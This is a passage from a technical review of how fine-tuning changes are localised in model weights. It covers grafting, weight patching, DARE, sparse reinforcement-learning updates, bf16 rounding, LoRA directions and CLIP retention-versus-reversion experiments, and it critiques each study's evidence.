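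Both optimisers produced models that could do the tasks, so whether a small sufficient region exists depends on the particular fine-tuning run, not just on the task and architecture. The failure to find a region is only limited evidence that none exists, because a search that starts from the weights that changed most and takes 100 steps can miss one.

Other changes to the training setup mattered less. Small regions also worked when a newly trained output layer replaced the prompt. GPT-2, a model that generates text from left to right, needed regions of 0.05 per cent, five times as large as RoBERTa's. When RoBERTa was trained on 50,000 examples per class instead of 4,096, about twelve times as many, it needed a region about three times as large, at 0.03 per cent.

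BitFit, which trains only the biases, scored 87.8 per cent on QNLI, nearly as good as full fine-tuning, but grafting the biases from a fully fine-tuned model did not work well at any size. Training the biases can therefore teach a model the task, but full fine-tuning did not store the skill there. The learned regions were mostly in the value matrices of attention, the first matrix of the MLP and the LayerNorm parameters, and for most tasks they were concentrated in the middle layers.

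### Separate regions for separate tasks

Panigrahi and colleagues also trained a single model on eight tasks at once and searched for a region for each. The regions barely overlapped, though those for similar tasks, such as two that classify the sentiment of reviews, overlapped somewhat more. Grafting one task's region onto the base model mainly improved that task and a few related ones. Combining the regions of several tasks recovered about 70 per cent of the gain on each, although the search had found each region separately. This worked even after AdamW training without a penalty on how far the weights moved. The researchers speculate that training on many tasks leads to more separation between them in the model.

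Some of the separation between regions comes from how the search starts. These searches began with an empty mask. When they began instead with a common set of the weights that changed most, the regions overlapped more and were less specific to their tasks. Finding separate regions for separate tasks also doesn't show that each task has only one, because a search returns a single sufficient set even when there are two, as in the earlier four-group example. Panigrahi and colleagues report that regions found from different training samples of the same task overlap heavily, which suggests that the search isn't picking arbitrarily among many equal candidates. But a search that always starts from the weights that changed most would tend to return similar regions anyway.

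In a small test of continual learning, a model was trained on QNLI, then news topics, then film reviews. Ordinary training left QNLI accuracy at 67.5 per cent. Restricting each task's training to its own region, and resetting everything outside the relevant regions to base values before each test, kept it at 86.5 per cent. This practical use requires only that the regions be sufficient.

These experiments test only sufficiency, because none of them restores a region to its base values inside the tuned model while leaving the other changes in place. For QNLI, the region alone recovers about 0.9 of the gain. Reverting that region could lose almost none of the gain, if the other 99.99 per cent of the delta supports the same answers, or almost all of it, if those answers depend on the region.

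### Moving one component at a time

The regions above are scattered sets of individual parameters, which makes it hard to tell what they do. Sun and colleagues introduced weight patching, which works with whole attention heads and neurons. They apply it to behaviour that is harder to score than a classification, such as writing a long answer without commas. Copying one tuned neuron into a base model is unlikely to make the model follow such an instruction, so the output would not show what the neuron contributes. Sun and colleagues therefore measure a change inside the model, in four steps.

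1. They run the tuned model on pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains the instruction. At each layer they average the difference between the two internal states, which gives a direction v associated with following the instruction.
2. They add each layer's direction to the base model's state and keep the layer where this does most to make the base model comply. For all six instructions they studied, the best layers were in the middle or later part of the network.
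3. They define F(M, x) as the similarity between v and the internal state of model M on prompt x, measured at that layer and at a fixed position in the text.
4. They copy the weights of one head or neuron c from the tuned model into the base model, leave the rest alone, and compute the average over prompts of

E(c) = [F(base + c, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)].

This score has the same form as recovery but uses an internal similarity instead of accuracy. A score of 0.1 means one component's changed weights close a tenth of the gap between the base and tuned models.

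The cost is one separate intervention for every component, and a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Sun and colleagues therefore also use a first-order approximation. It replaces the numerator with the sum, over the component's parameters, of

Δθₚ × ∂F/∂θₚ.

This again multiplies each parameter's change by its sensitivity, as in the search for grafting regions, but now for an internal score. One gradient computation per prompt gives the sensitivities of all the parameters, so every component can be scored at once. The table compares the two methods for neurons, with results averaged over the six instructions and both methods run on three consumer graphics cards.

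| Llama model | Exact patching | Approximation | Overlap of the top 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| 8 billion | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| 13 billion | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

For attention heads, the two methods agreed on about two-thirds of the top 20 at every model size. Sun and colleagues treat the approximation as a way to shortlist components for the exact test, which seems right, since in the largest model it missed half of the neurons that exact patching ranked highest. The approximation assumes that the score changes linearly with the weights. But a neuron in these models multiplies its gate by its up-projection, so changing both can have an effect that neither change has alone, and adding their separate slopes misses that effect. Exact patching captures such interactions within a neuron but not between neurons,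 because it patches only one neuron at a time.

#### From an internal score to an answer

A high score shows that a component's changed weights, placed in an otherwise unchanged base model, push the model's internal state towards a direction that the tuned model uses, so they are sufficient to produce some of that internal signal. The second step partly connects the signal to behaviour, because adding v directly makes the base model comply more often. But that step adds v at the strength typical of the tuned model. One neuron supplies only a small fraction of that strength, which may not visibly change the text.

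The score also misses any component after the chosen layer. These later components cannot affect a state that the model has already computed, so they would score zero even if they turned the signal into capital letters. Sun and colleagues scored them separately, by how close they brought the base model's next-word probabilities to the tuned model's. Among these components, neurons restored much more of the behaviour than heads did.

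The best evidence about output comes from copying many components at once. When Sun and colleagues copied the top 5 per cent of head and neuron parameters into the base models and checked the answers automatically, the resulting models recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' ability to follow the instructions. Components chosen by weight patching consistently did better than the same share chosen by activation patching. The chosen components were also partly specific to each instruction. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually helped with that instruction more than it helped with others.

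This is also a sufficiency result, but the update is much less sparse than a RoBERTa graft. Five per cent of those parameters in the 3-billion-parameter model is more than a hundred million, compared with fewer than 8,500 in the graft. The experiments differ in model, task and search method, so the gap doesn't show that instruction-following is inherently spread across more parameters. Moving whole neurons also transfers thousands of parameters that a finer search might have excluded.

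### Channels chosen by activation

Both methods so far judge a parameter's change by its effect on some score. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the channels that behaved most differently between two models and copied their weights. A channel is one output of a weight matrix, together with the row of weights that computes it.

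The main experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models derived from the same pretrained model, the general assistant Qwen2.5-Instruct and the mathematics specialist Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. The specialist averaged 88.2 per cent on mathematics in English and Chinese, against the assistant's 78.0. On science questions in nine other languages, it scored only 12.3, against the assistant's 25.5. The aim was to restore the specialist's science score without harming its mathematics.

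Jin and colleagues ran both models on the same science texts, averaged the absolute difference in each channel's output, and selected the top 1 per cent of channels for each language. The selections for all nine languages together covered 4.73 per cent of the parameters. They then moved the specialist's weights in those channels 40 per cent of the way towards the assistant's. Science accuracy rose to 16.0 and mathematics fell to 87.4. The science gain recovered 3.7 of the 13.2 missing points, or 0.28. Further training raised the science score to 19.2, but it updated every parameter and used a larger selection of channels, so that result provides little evidence about the original selection. The same training without any transfer reached 16.7.

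The recovered ability may not have been scientific knowledge. The questions came from GPQA, a difficult science test with four options per question, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The assistant scored 25.5, which is no better than guessing. The specialist scored 12.3, well below chance, which suggests that many of its replies did not contain a usable choice. The transferred channels may have helped the specialist give a valid answer in Arabic or Swahili, as in the earlier example of a fine-tune that mostly teaches a model to reply with a letter.

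The overlap between the selected channels is consistent with this reading. In English, 68 per cent of the top channels for mathematics were also top channels for science, and in Arabic 81 per cent were. The English and Arabic channels for mathematics overlapped by only about 25 per cent. Jin and colleagues conclude that abilities occupy largely separate channels, but the division seems to follow language more than subject. In Llama-2 models, which they tested only in English, the channels for mathematics, science and code overlapped by more than 80 per cent.

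The channels whose weights change most are a poor guide to the channels whose activations differ most. Jin and colleagues also ranked channels by how far their weights differed between the two Qwen models, and compared the top 1 per cent with the top 1 per cent by activation. For mathematics and science in English and Arabic, the lists overlapped by 3.8 to 5.6 per cent, against 1 per cent expected by chance. Many of their other comparisons showed more overlap, though the lists were never close to identical. For the same pair of models, the overlap was 2.7 per cent for mathematics in Chinese and 21.7 per cent in Hungarian, and in the Llama-2 models it ranged from 9 to 36 per cent.

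Jin and colleagues take the low overlap to mean that activations reveal parameters that matter for an ability but that fine-tuning may not have trained well. A simpler explanation for at least some of the low overlap is that a channel can rank near the top because its input changed, even though its own weights hardly moved, like the relay heads that activation patching picks out. Their comparison with TIES, a merging method that keeps the largest individual weight changes, is better support for choosing by activation, because TIES raised the science score only to 13.0. But TIES selects single parameters and the activation method selects whole channels, so the two differ in more than how they rank importance.

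## Would other subsets have worked as well?

When a small part of a fine-tuning update reproduces a behaviour, this shows where the behaviour lies only if comparable parts fail to reproduce it. Suppose one tenth of the changed weights recovers 95 per cent of a fine-tuning gain. If almost any other tenth would have done the same, the result shows that the update contains more than the behaviour needs, and the search just happened to select this tenth.

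The usual check is a matched random control, which is a random subset with as many parameters in each layer as the chosen one. Panigrahi and colleagues' random regions scored no better than chance on QNLI, and Liao and colleagues use count-matched random subsets in CLIP for the same purpose. But matching the count may not be enough, because a search that favours large changes returns a subset whose total change is bigger than that of a random subset of the same size. The random subset may then fail simply because it barely alters the model. A stricter control also matches the total size of the change, or scales up the random subset's changes to match.

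### Dropping changes at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that random subsets often work well when scaled up. Its method, DARE (drop and rescale), sets each entry of the delta to zero with probability p, then divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, the expected fraction kept. With p = 0.9, about a tenth of the parameters change, each by ten times as much as in the tuned model. The method needs no search, data or retraining.

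To see why the division helps, take one output of a weight matrix, to which the full delta adds Σⱼ Δwⱼ xⱼ. After dropping and rescaling, each term has the average value

(1 − p) × Δwⱼ xⱼ / (1 − p) + p × 0 = Δwⱼ xⱼ,

so on average the output receives the same addition as before. Any single random draw misses this average, with an error whose variance is

p / (1 − p) × Σⱼ (Δwⱼ xⱼ)².

If 4,096 inputs contribute equally and in the same direction, the typical error is about 5 per cent of the total at p = 0.9, 16 per cent at p = 0.99 and 156 per cent at p = 0.9999. Real contributions partly cancel, which makes the relative error larger. The formula may still help explain why more of the changes can be dropped in bigger models, which have more inputs to average over, and why dropping works less well when the changes are large.

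Yu and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the changes from models tuned for mathematics, coding or following instructions, and from small BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, without much loss in performance. A mathematics model with 70 billion parameters still performed well with 99 per cent removed, though its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed. In these tests they rescaled the changes that remained. Without rescaling, removing even 30 or 40 per cent noticeably hurt performance.

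Keeping the largest changes usually worked less well than keeping random ones, and rescaling the largest changes made the results far worse. When 70 per cent of the changes were dropped and only the largest kept, rescaling cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 46.7 to 0.4. The largest changes already make up more than their share of the total, so dividing them by the fraction that was kept makes the total too large.

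DARE also depends on which base model the weight changes are measured from. The coding model WizardCoder-Python-13B started from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 after further training on 500 billion tokens of code. Its weights mostly differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but many differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Dropping 10 per cent of the changes from Llama 2 cut its score on a coding test from 63.4 to zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that DARE suits changes within about 0.002. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attribute DARE's failures to an excessive rescaling factor and to a high mean and variance in the changes. They get better results at high drop rates by adjusting the factor.

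Where DARE works, one could split a delta into ten random tenths, and each, scaled up tenfold, would probably reproduce most of the behaviour, so it would make no sense to call any of them the behaviour's location. The grafted regions in RoBERTa differ because they are a thousand times smaller than a tenth of the model, and random regions of that size failed. Those random regions were not rescaled, but restoring their expected total would mean multiplying every change by 10,000, far beyond anything in the DARE experiments. The size at which random subsets stop working therefore matters as much as the size of the chosen subset, because showing that a subset above that size is sufficient gives almost no evidence about where the behaviour is located.

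### Finding a skill or learning it

Even when random subsets fail, a chosen subset may work because of how it was selected. The search for grafting regions used the task's own data, and a good enough search might find a combination of changes that produces the skill even though the changes were unrelated to it.

Choosing which weights to keep can be enough to give a network an ability. The choice works much as it does with sums: twenty random numbers have more than a million subsets, and for almost any target near the middle of the range of possible sums, some subset has a sum very close to it. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) took an image-recognition network with random weights and trained only a mask that selected which weights to keep. The resulting subnetwork matched ResNet-34, a network trained in the ordinary way,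 on the ImageNet photographs. The weights themselves had never been trained, so the ability came from training the mask.

That experiment could keep a large share of the network, while a RoBERTa graft keeps at most one parameter in ten thousand. But choosing even such a small region leaves plenty of room for learning. There are about 2^125,000 ways to choose 8,500 parameters from 85 million, so the choice could in principle encode 125,000 yes-or-no facts, while the larger two-class training sets had only 8,192 examples. Each region mostly helps its own task, but that doesn't rule out learning through the choice of region, because a mask that had learned to judge film reviews would also be specific to film reviews.

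The search's failures are better evidence. It found no good small region after ordinary AdamW training, although it had the same task data and just as many parameters to choose from. If it could learn the task from any set of changes, it should have succeeded there too. The search alone is therefore unlikely to explain the successful cases, though the comparison is imperfect because AdamW and SGD produce changes of different sizes.

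A direct test would fit a mask to an unrelated delta. A researcher would fine-tune the same base model on another task, such as sorting news by topic, with the same optimiser and a similar amount of training, then run the film-review search on the news delta with the same review data, size limit and number of steps. If the mask recovers almost nothing, the original result depended on what film-review training had put into the delta. If the original mask recovers 0.9 and the unrelated one 0.6, only the difference is evidence of stored skill. Shuffling the original delta's entries within each matrix is another useful control because it preserves the sizes of the changes but destroys their positions. Testing the mask on new examples can't replace either control, because a skill learned while fitting the mask would also carry over to new examples.

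### Training a chosen subset afresh

Some experiments train only a chosen set of parameters, starting from the base model, instead of extracting part of a finished update. Success shows that the task can be learned by changing only those parameters, but not that ordinary fine-tuning stores what it learns in them. For example, training only the biases works, but grafting the biases from a fine-tuned model onto the base model does not.

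Work on intrinsic dimension takes this to an extreme. Instead of picking out particular weights, it restricts training to a few random combinations of all of them:

θ = θ₀ + P z.

Here P is a fixed random matrix, and z is a short list of numbers to train. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of z that gives a satisfactory result, commonly 90 per cent of the full model's score. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) reached that level with a RoBERTa model on a paraphrase-recognition test by training only 200 numbers. This doesn't show that the skill is located in those 200 directions, because P was chosen at random before training began. Many other random choices would presumably have worked too, and ordinary fine-tuning isn't restricted to any of them.

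LoRA also trains a restricted update from scratch. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) explains that one of each pair of thin matrices starts at zero and the other at random values, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. Such methods often perform about as well as full fine-tuning, though LoRA can generalise worse and sometimes fails. A LoRA adapter is a real delta, and researchers can study what its parts do. But they choose which layers to adapt before training, so the adapter's location is no evidence of where an unrestricted run would have made its changes.

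### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, training itself seems to select a small subset of the parameters. The model typically writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains a model to reproduce answers that someone has supplied. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the parameters unchanged, against 6 to 15 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. The parameters that reinforcement learning did change were scattered across nearly all the weight matrices.

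Mukherjee and colleagues then asked whether training only the changed parameters was enough. After a full run, they marked every parameter that had changed, returned to the starting model and repeated the run with the same data and settings, updating only the marked parameters. They tried this with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and with PRIME, which here trained the model on its own attempts at mathematics problems. The restricted DPO model averaged 41.9 per cent on five reasoning tests, against 40.3 for the full one. With PRIME, the restricted model scored 72.2 on a mathematics test, against 69.8 for the full one.

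The restricted runs also ended with nearly the same weights as the full ones. With DPO, 94 per cent of the parameters matched to within 0.00001, and with PRIME 90.5 per cent did. All of them matched to within 0.0001, but that is a loose standard because the learning rate was at most 0.0000005, so a parameter would need roughly 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far. Many parameters of the starting model would also be within 0.0001 of their values after full fine-tuning.

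This result is about training a chosen subset, even though the subset came from a finished update. Extracting the subset would be trivial, because it contains every recorded change. Mukherjee and colleagues did not train a random subset of the same size, so it remains open whether another subset would have trained just as well. Their repeat runs suggest considerable freedom in which parameters change. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7 per cent of the parameters. About 60 per cent of the parameters changed in one run also changed in the other, well above the 36.7 per cent expected by chance, but the remaining 40 per cent did not.

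In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose subsets using only the starting model's weights, without looking at any update. They called weights "principal" if they contribute most to each matrix's dominant directions. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the worst results of the subsets they compared. Training the non-principal weights together with the small ones, about 70 per cent of the parameters, followed the full run most closely and reached comparable accuracy. So a subset chosen in advance can work, at least when it is this large, but some large subsets do much worse than others.

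### Changes too small to record

Some of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models use bfloat16 (bf16), a number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 20 full-sized steps in the same direction.

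*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step of reinforcement learning, about 99 per cent of the parameters had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99 per cent kept the same bf16 value from one step to the next. Training software usually holds a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small updates add up until some are large enough to change the bf16 value, so the share of unchanged parameters is lower over a whole run than over a single step.

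Two other observations support this explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear. Their paper and Miahi and Belilovsky's both cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) as finding that the sparsity largely or entirely vanishes in 32-bit arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues report that the extra precision did not improve task performance. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) treats the lost changes as a hidden mismatch between training and inference, and proposes a one-line fix.

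The share of parameters counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, which hides some real changes to very small weights. With a tolerance a thousand times tighter, the unchanged share of one model fell from 96 to 72 per cent. Across the 12 models they checked this way, 12 to 50 per cent of parameters had changed, compared with the 5 to 30 per cent reported in the paper's abstract. Zhu and colleagues used a test designed for bf16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of parameters unchanged, still more than the 0.6 to 19 per cent under supervised fine-tuning.

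Researchers disagree about what else leaves parameters unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues point to the training data. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers left 91 per cent of its parameters unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar data left only 7 or 8 per cent unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky stress that reinforcement learning needs low learning rates to remain stable, and that these rates keep most steps below the rounding threshold.

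Zhu and colleagues argue that training favours certain weights and that rounding only makes this preference visible. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and found that the changed positions overlapped more than chance would predict. When they rotated some of a model's matrices, which changed the individual numbers but not the model's function, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. They attribute the preference to the structure of the pretrained weights. But the rounding threshold is proportional to a weight's size, so small weights should register changes more easily in every run, and rotation alters which weights are small. Zhu and colleagues also report that the changed weights are disproportionately small. Their rotation experiment therefore doesn't show whether the overlap comes from the pretrained structure or from rounding.

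The recorded changes are sufficient in the sense that the stored bf16 model differs from its base only in those changes, and whatever rounding discarded cannot affect its answers. But rounding weakens the inference that training selected those parameters because they mattered to the task. Some may appear among the recorded changes only because their values were small enough for a widespread adjustment to survive rounding. The sparsity of an update may also reveal little about behaviour, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that it did not consistently predict how much of its earlier abilities a model forgot.

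### Directions inside a LoRA adapter

We can also compare a chosen subset with a random one inside a LoRA adapter, where the natural units are directions instead of individual weights. An adapter adds B A h to a matrix's output, where h is the input and A and B are two thin matrices. The columns of B determine the directions in which the adapter can change the output. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, train an ordinary adapter for a while and then rewrite B as U C, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. This leaves the adapter's output essentially unchanged. They then freeze U and continue training the rest, a method they call Learned-Basis LoRA.

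To test for sparsity, they removed one direction at a time and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. They then kept only the top 4 or top 32 directions across the whole adapter and compared these with the same number of random directions. The table gives percentage accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, averaged over two training seeds. Both models have about 3 billion parameters.

| Task and model | Base | Full LoRA | Top 4 | Random 4 | Top 32 | Random 32 |
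|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen | 32.4 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 30.9 | 55.3 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 48.4 | 61.9 | 51.4 | 49.0 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| MathQA, Qwen | 10.9 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 10.7 | 50.4 | 16.2 |
| MathQA, Llama | 37.1 | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.3 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| AQuA, Qwen | 32.3 | 37.2 | 35.4 | 32.5 | 36.8 | 34.5 |
| AQuA, Llama | 24.4 | 26.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 21.5 |

On GSM8K with Qwen, the top 32 directions recover about 0.8 of the gain and the random ones recover none. Qwen's results on GSM8K and MathQA, and Llama's on GSM8K, are strong evidence that the choice of directions matters. The other rows are much less clear, because each test has only about 256 questions and a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. Qwen's base score on MathQA is 10.9 per cent, well below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options, so much of its gain there may come from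 learning the answer format, as with the GPQA scores.

The paper's other comparisons are weaker evidence of where the behaviour is located. In one, Sato and colleagues projected a trained adapter onto either the learned directions or a random set and discarded the rest. On GSM8K with Qwen, the learned directions held 96 per cent of the adapter's squared size and the random ones 0.6 per cent. The random version failed, as one would expect after removing nearly the whole update. In another test, keeping two or four directions in each matrix worked at least as well as keeping eight. But the models were then trained further, so this test shows how few directions were enough to finish learning the task.

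Sato and colleagues also report that the most important directions cluster in late layers, in the query, attention-output and MLP-output matrices. They had placed adapters only in those matrices, in the last four of the layers they targeted, so the effects could not have appeared anywhere else. The directions are also not unique. Rotating them within the space they span gave mixed results, and the researchers do not claim that any one set of directions is the right one.

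## Does undoing the same changes remove the behaviour?

Panigrahi and colleagues tested their regions only for sufficiency. In their CLIP study, Liao and colleagues tested both retention and reversion on the same groups of weights, so we can compare what each group recovers on its own with what the tuned model loses without it.

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) provides a precedent for reversion. It resets one layer of a trained network to its values from before training and tests the network without retraining. A layer is "ambient" if performance barely falls, and "critical" otherwise. An ambient layer looks unimportant, and Liao and colleagues at first expected something similar of the value-output (VO) updates in attention. They predicted that reverting these updates would lower accuracy by at most 5 points, and that keeping only these updates would recover at most a quarter of the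 gain. The reversions alone would have given them little reason to doubt this, since accuracy fell by no more than 5 points in four of their five settings. But keeping only the VO updates recovered 43 to 87 per cent of the gain.

### The five settings

CLIP turns an image into one vector and each class name into another, then picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Liao and colleagues kept the class vectors fixed and fine-tuned only the last six layers of the image network. They trained one model on each of four datasets, which covered the 13 synthetic chart patterns (Charts), ten kinds of land use in satellite images (EuroSAT), 100 types of aircraft (Aircraft) and 102 kinds of flower (Flowers102). These four runs used the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, and a fifth run repeated Flowers102 on the smaller ViT-B/16. All five used the same learning rate and batch size. The Charts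 test set had 780 newly generated images, and the other test sets had 2,000 images each.

The VO group in the larger model has about 12.6 million weights, a sixth of those in the tuned attention and MLP matrices and more than a thousand times as many as in a RoBERTa graft. The study therefore tests whole components and provides little evidence about sparse subsets. The LayerNorm updates hardly matter here, since keeping only those updates recovered none of the accuracy gain.

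### Recovery and cost

The recovery figures below are as reported in the study. The loss figures are each reported loss of accuracy divided by the fine-tuning gain, which puts them on the same scale as the recoveries.

| Setting | Accuracy before and after (%) | VO recovery | VO cost | MLP recovery | MLP cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6, 98.5 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | 47.0, 97.7 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
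| Flowers102 | 78.7, 99.0 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Flowers102, smaller model | 69.7, 97.4 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Aircraft | 31.1, 74.3 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The contrast is greatest on Charts. Adding the VO updates to the base model raises accuracy from 13.6 to 82.2 per cent, which recovers 0.808 of the gain from fine-tuning. Reverting the same updates in the tuned model leaves accuracy at 98.5 per cent, plus or minus about 0.8 points. In two more training runs with different random seeds, reverting them raised accuracy very slightly. The MLP updates recover 0.989 of the gain on their own, and reverting them lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points.

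The identity c(S) = 1 − g(R) converts each of these costs into the recovery of everything else in the update. The gain was 84.87 points on Charts and 43.25 on Aircraft, so the arithmetic is:

- Charts without VO: 1 − 0 / 84.87 = 1.00
- Charts without MLP: 1 − 1.41 / 84.87 = 0.98
- Aircraft without VO: 1 − 6.05 / 43.25 = 0.86
- Aircraft without MLP: 1 − 12.70 / 43.25 = 0.71

On Charts, then, the MLP updates recover 0.99 of the gain and everything except the MLP updates recovers 0.98. These two parts of the update share no weights, and either one alone gives the base model nearly all of the gain, which is why reverting the other does so little. In another of the study's measurements, reverting the VO and query-key (QK) updates together lowered the score by 0.9 points. This implies that the remaining updates recover 0.989 of the gain, the same figure as for the MLP updates alone.

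The two parts overlap less on Aircraft, where reverting VO lowers the score by 6.1 points and reverting the MLP lowers it by 12.7. The recoveries of the MLP and of everything else add up to 1.39, compared with 1.97 on Charts. A total of 1 would mean no overlap. Each group still recovers much more alone than the tuned model loses without it. The largest proportional loss from reverting a single group was 0.45 of the gain from fine-tuning, when the MLP was reverted in the smaller model.

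For VO, the study's two operations are not exact complements because they treat some biases differently. The biases change retained accuracy by about a quarter of a point on both Charts and EuroSAT, which is far too little to explain the contrast. The MLP masks do not have this mismatch.

### Accuracy, loss and margin

Unchanged accuracy could mean that the VO updates have no effect in the tuned model, or that they have an effect accuracy doesn't measure. Liao and colleagues therefore repeated both tests with two continuous measures, cross-entropy loss and margin. Cross-entropy loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct class. The margin is the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class.

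On Charts and EuroSAT, the loss results resembled the accuracy results. Reverting VO changed the loss by −0.008 and 0.004, neither clearly different from zero. The VO updates alone recovered 0.75 and 0.82 of the improvement in loss. In the other three settings, reverting VO raised the loss by 0.04 to 0.20.

The average margin fell in all five settings, by between 1.0 and 2.9. On Charts, reverting VO lowered it from 7.6 to 6.1 without changing accuracy. Reverting the MLP lowered the margin by 5.1, about two-thirds of the tuned model's 7.6, but reduced accuracy by only 1.4 points.

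Liao and colleagues take the loss results as evidence that the contrast isn't just a product of accuracy being an all-or-nothing measure. But cross-entropy also levels off once a model is confident. If the correct class has one serious competitor, a margin of 6.1 gives it a probability of about 99.8 per cent and a margin of 7.6 gives it 99.95 per cent, a difference in loss of less than 0.002. A large change in margin can therefore have little effect on the loss for images the model already classifies confidently, so the agreement between cross-entropy and accuracy is weaker support than it seems.

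The margin doesn't level off in this way. The table shows the sum of the recoveries of VO, QK and the MLP for each measure, using the study's figures. Without overlap, each total would be about 1.

| Setting | Accuracy | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 2.13 | 2.20 | 1.12 |
| EuroSAT | 2.18 | 2.27 | 0.93 |
| Flowers102 | 1.61 | 1.75 | 0.96 |
| Flowers102, smaller model | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.96 |
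| Aircraft | 1.30 | 1.44 | 0.84 |

Most of the apparent overlap disappears when we measure margin instead of accuracy. The VO updates recover between 0.23 and 0.28 of the margin gain in every setting, even though their recovery of accuracy varies from 0.43 to 0.87. So the difference between Charts and Aircraft may have little to do with where fine-tuning made its useful changes. On Charts, the tuned model seems to classify most images correctly by such a wide margin that a fraction of the update is enough to get them right.

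Comparing the margin recovered with the margin lost is harder, because the study reports losses in raw units and doesn't give the base models' margins. Using the ratio between two groups avoids this problem. If the groups' contributions are additive, the ratio of VO loss to MLP loss should equal the ratio of VO recovery to MLP recovery.

| Setting | VO loss ÷ MLP loss | VO recovery ÷ MLP recovery |
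|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| EuroSAT | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Flowers102 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Flowers102, smaller model | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Aircraft | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The ratios nearly match in every setting except Charts. This fits the idea of separate contributions but doesn't prove it, because the ratios would also match if both losses were too large or too small by the same factor.

We can also put limits on the normalised cost for Charts. The base model gets 86 per cent of the charts wrong, so its average margin is presumably negative and the gain in margin is more than 7.6. Reverting VO loses 1.5, less than 0.20 of the gain, while VO alone recovers 0.28. The gap between recovery and cost is therefore between about 0.08 and 0.28 by margin, compared with 0.81 by accuracy. At least roughly two-thirds of the accuracy gap arises because accuracy saturates. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of the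 same kind of distortion in activation patching.

Accuracy is still the right measure for someone who wants to remove the ability to read charts, because a model that classifies them as well as before has kept the ability, even if its margins have changed. But the margins show that the VO updates contribute something to the tuned model.

### Random subsets of the same size

To check whether the choice of VO weights mattered, Liao and colleagues compared them with random subsets of the same size in each layer. Each subset kept a random sixth of the changes to the attention and MLP matrices and undid all the other changes. They drew ten subsets per setting, and VO did better than all ten each time. VO recovered 0.75 of the loss improvement on Charts and 0.50 on Aircraft, while the random subsets averaged 0.56 and 0.28. Accuracy on Aircraft, which is well short of its ceiling, was 49.3 per cent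 with the VO weights and 40.4 per cent with the best random subset.

The random subsets are at a disadvantage, however, because VO retention applies the full change to two matrices. As in the DARE calculation, keeping a random sixth of the changes to a matrix shifts its output, on average, by only a sixth as much as the full update. A random hybrid therefore behaves roughly like a model with the whole update scaled down to one-sixth strength, yet on Charts it still recovers more than half of the improvement in loss.

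Liao and colleagues did not rescale the random subsets, which might match or beat VO here if they were scaled up sixfold, as in DARE. The comparison shows that VO does better than an equal number of unscaled random changes, which is a weaker result than showing that the behaviour is located in VO. They also ran no random control for the MLP, which has four times as many weights as VO.

### Do the parts correct the same mistakes?

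Two groups could each recover most of the gain by getting different images right. To check this, Liao and colleagues took the images that the base model had misclassified and counted how many VO retention and MLP retention both corrected. The shares were 79 per cent on Charts, 81 per cent on EuroSAT, 52 per cent on Flowers102, 40 per cent on Flowers102 with the smaller model and 25 per cent on Aircraft.

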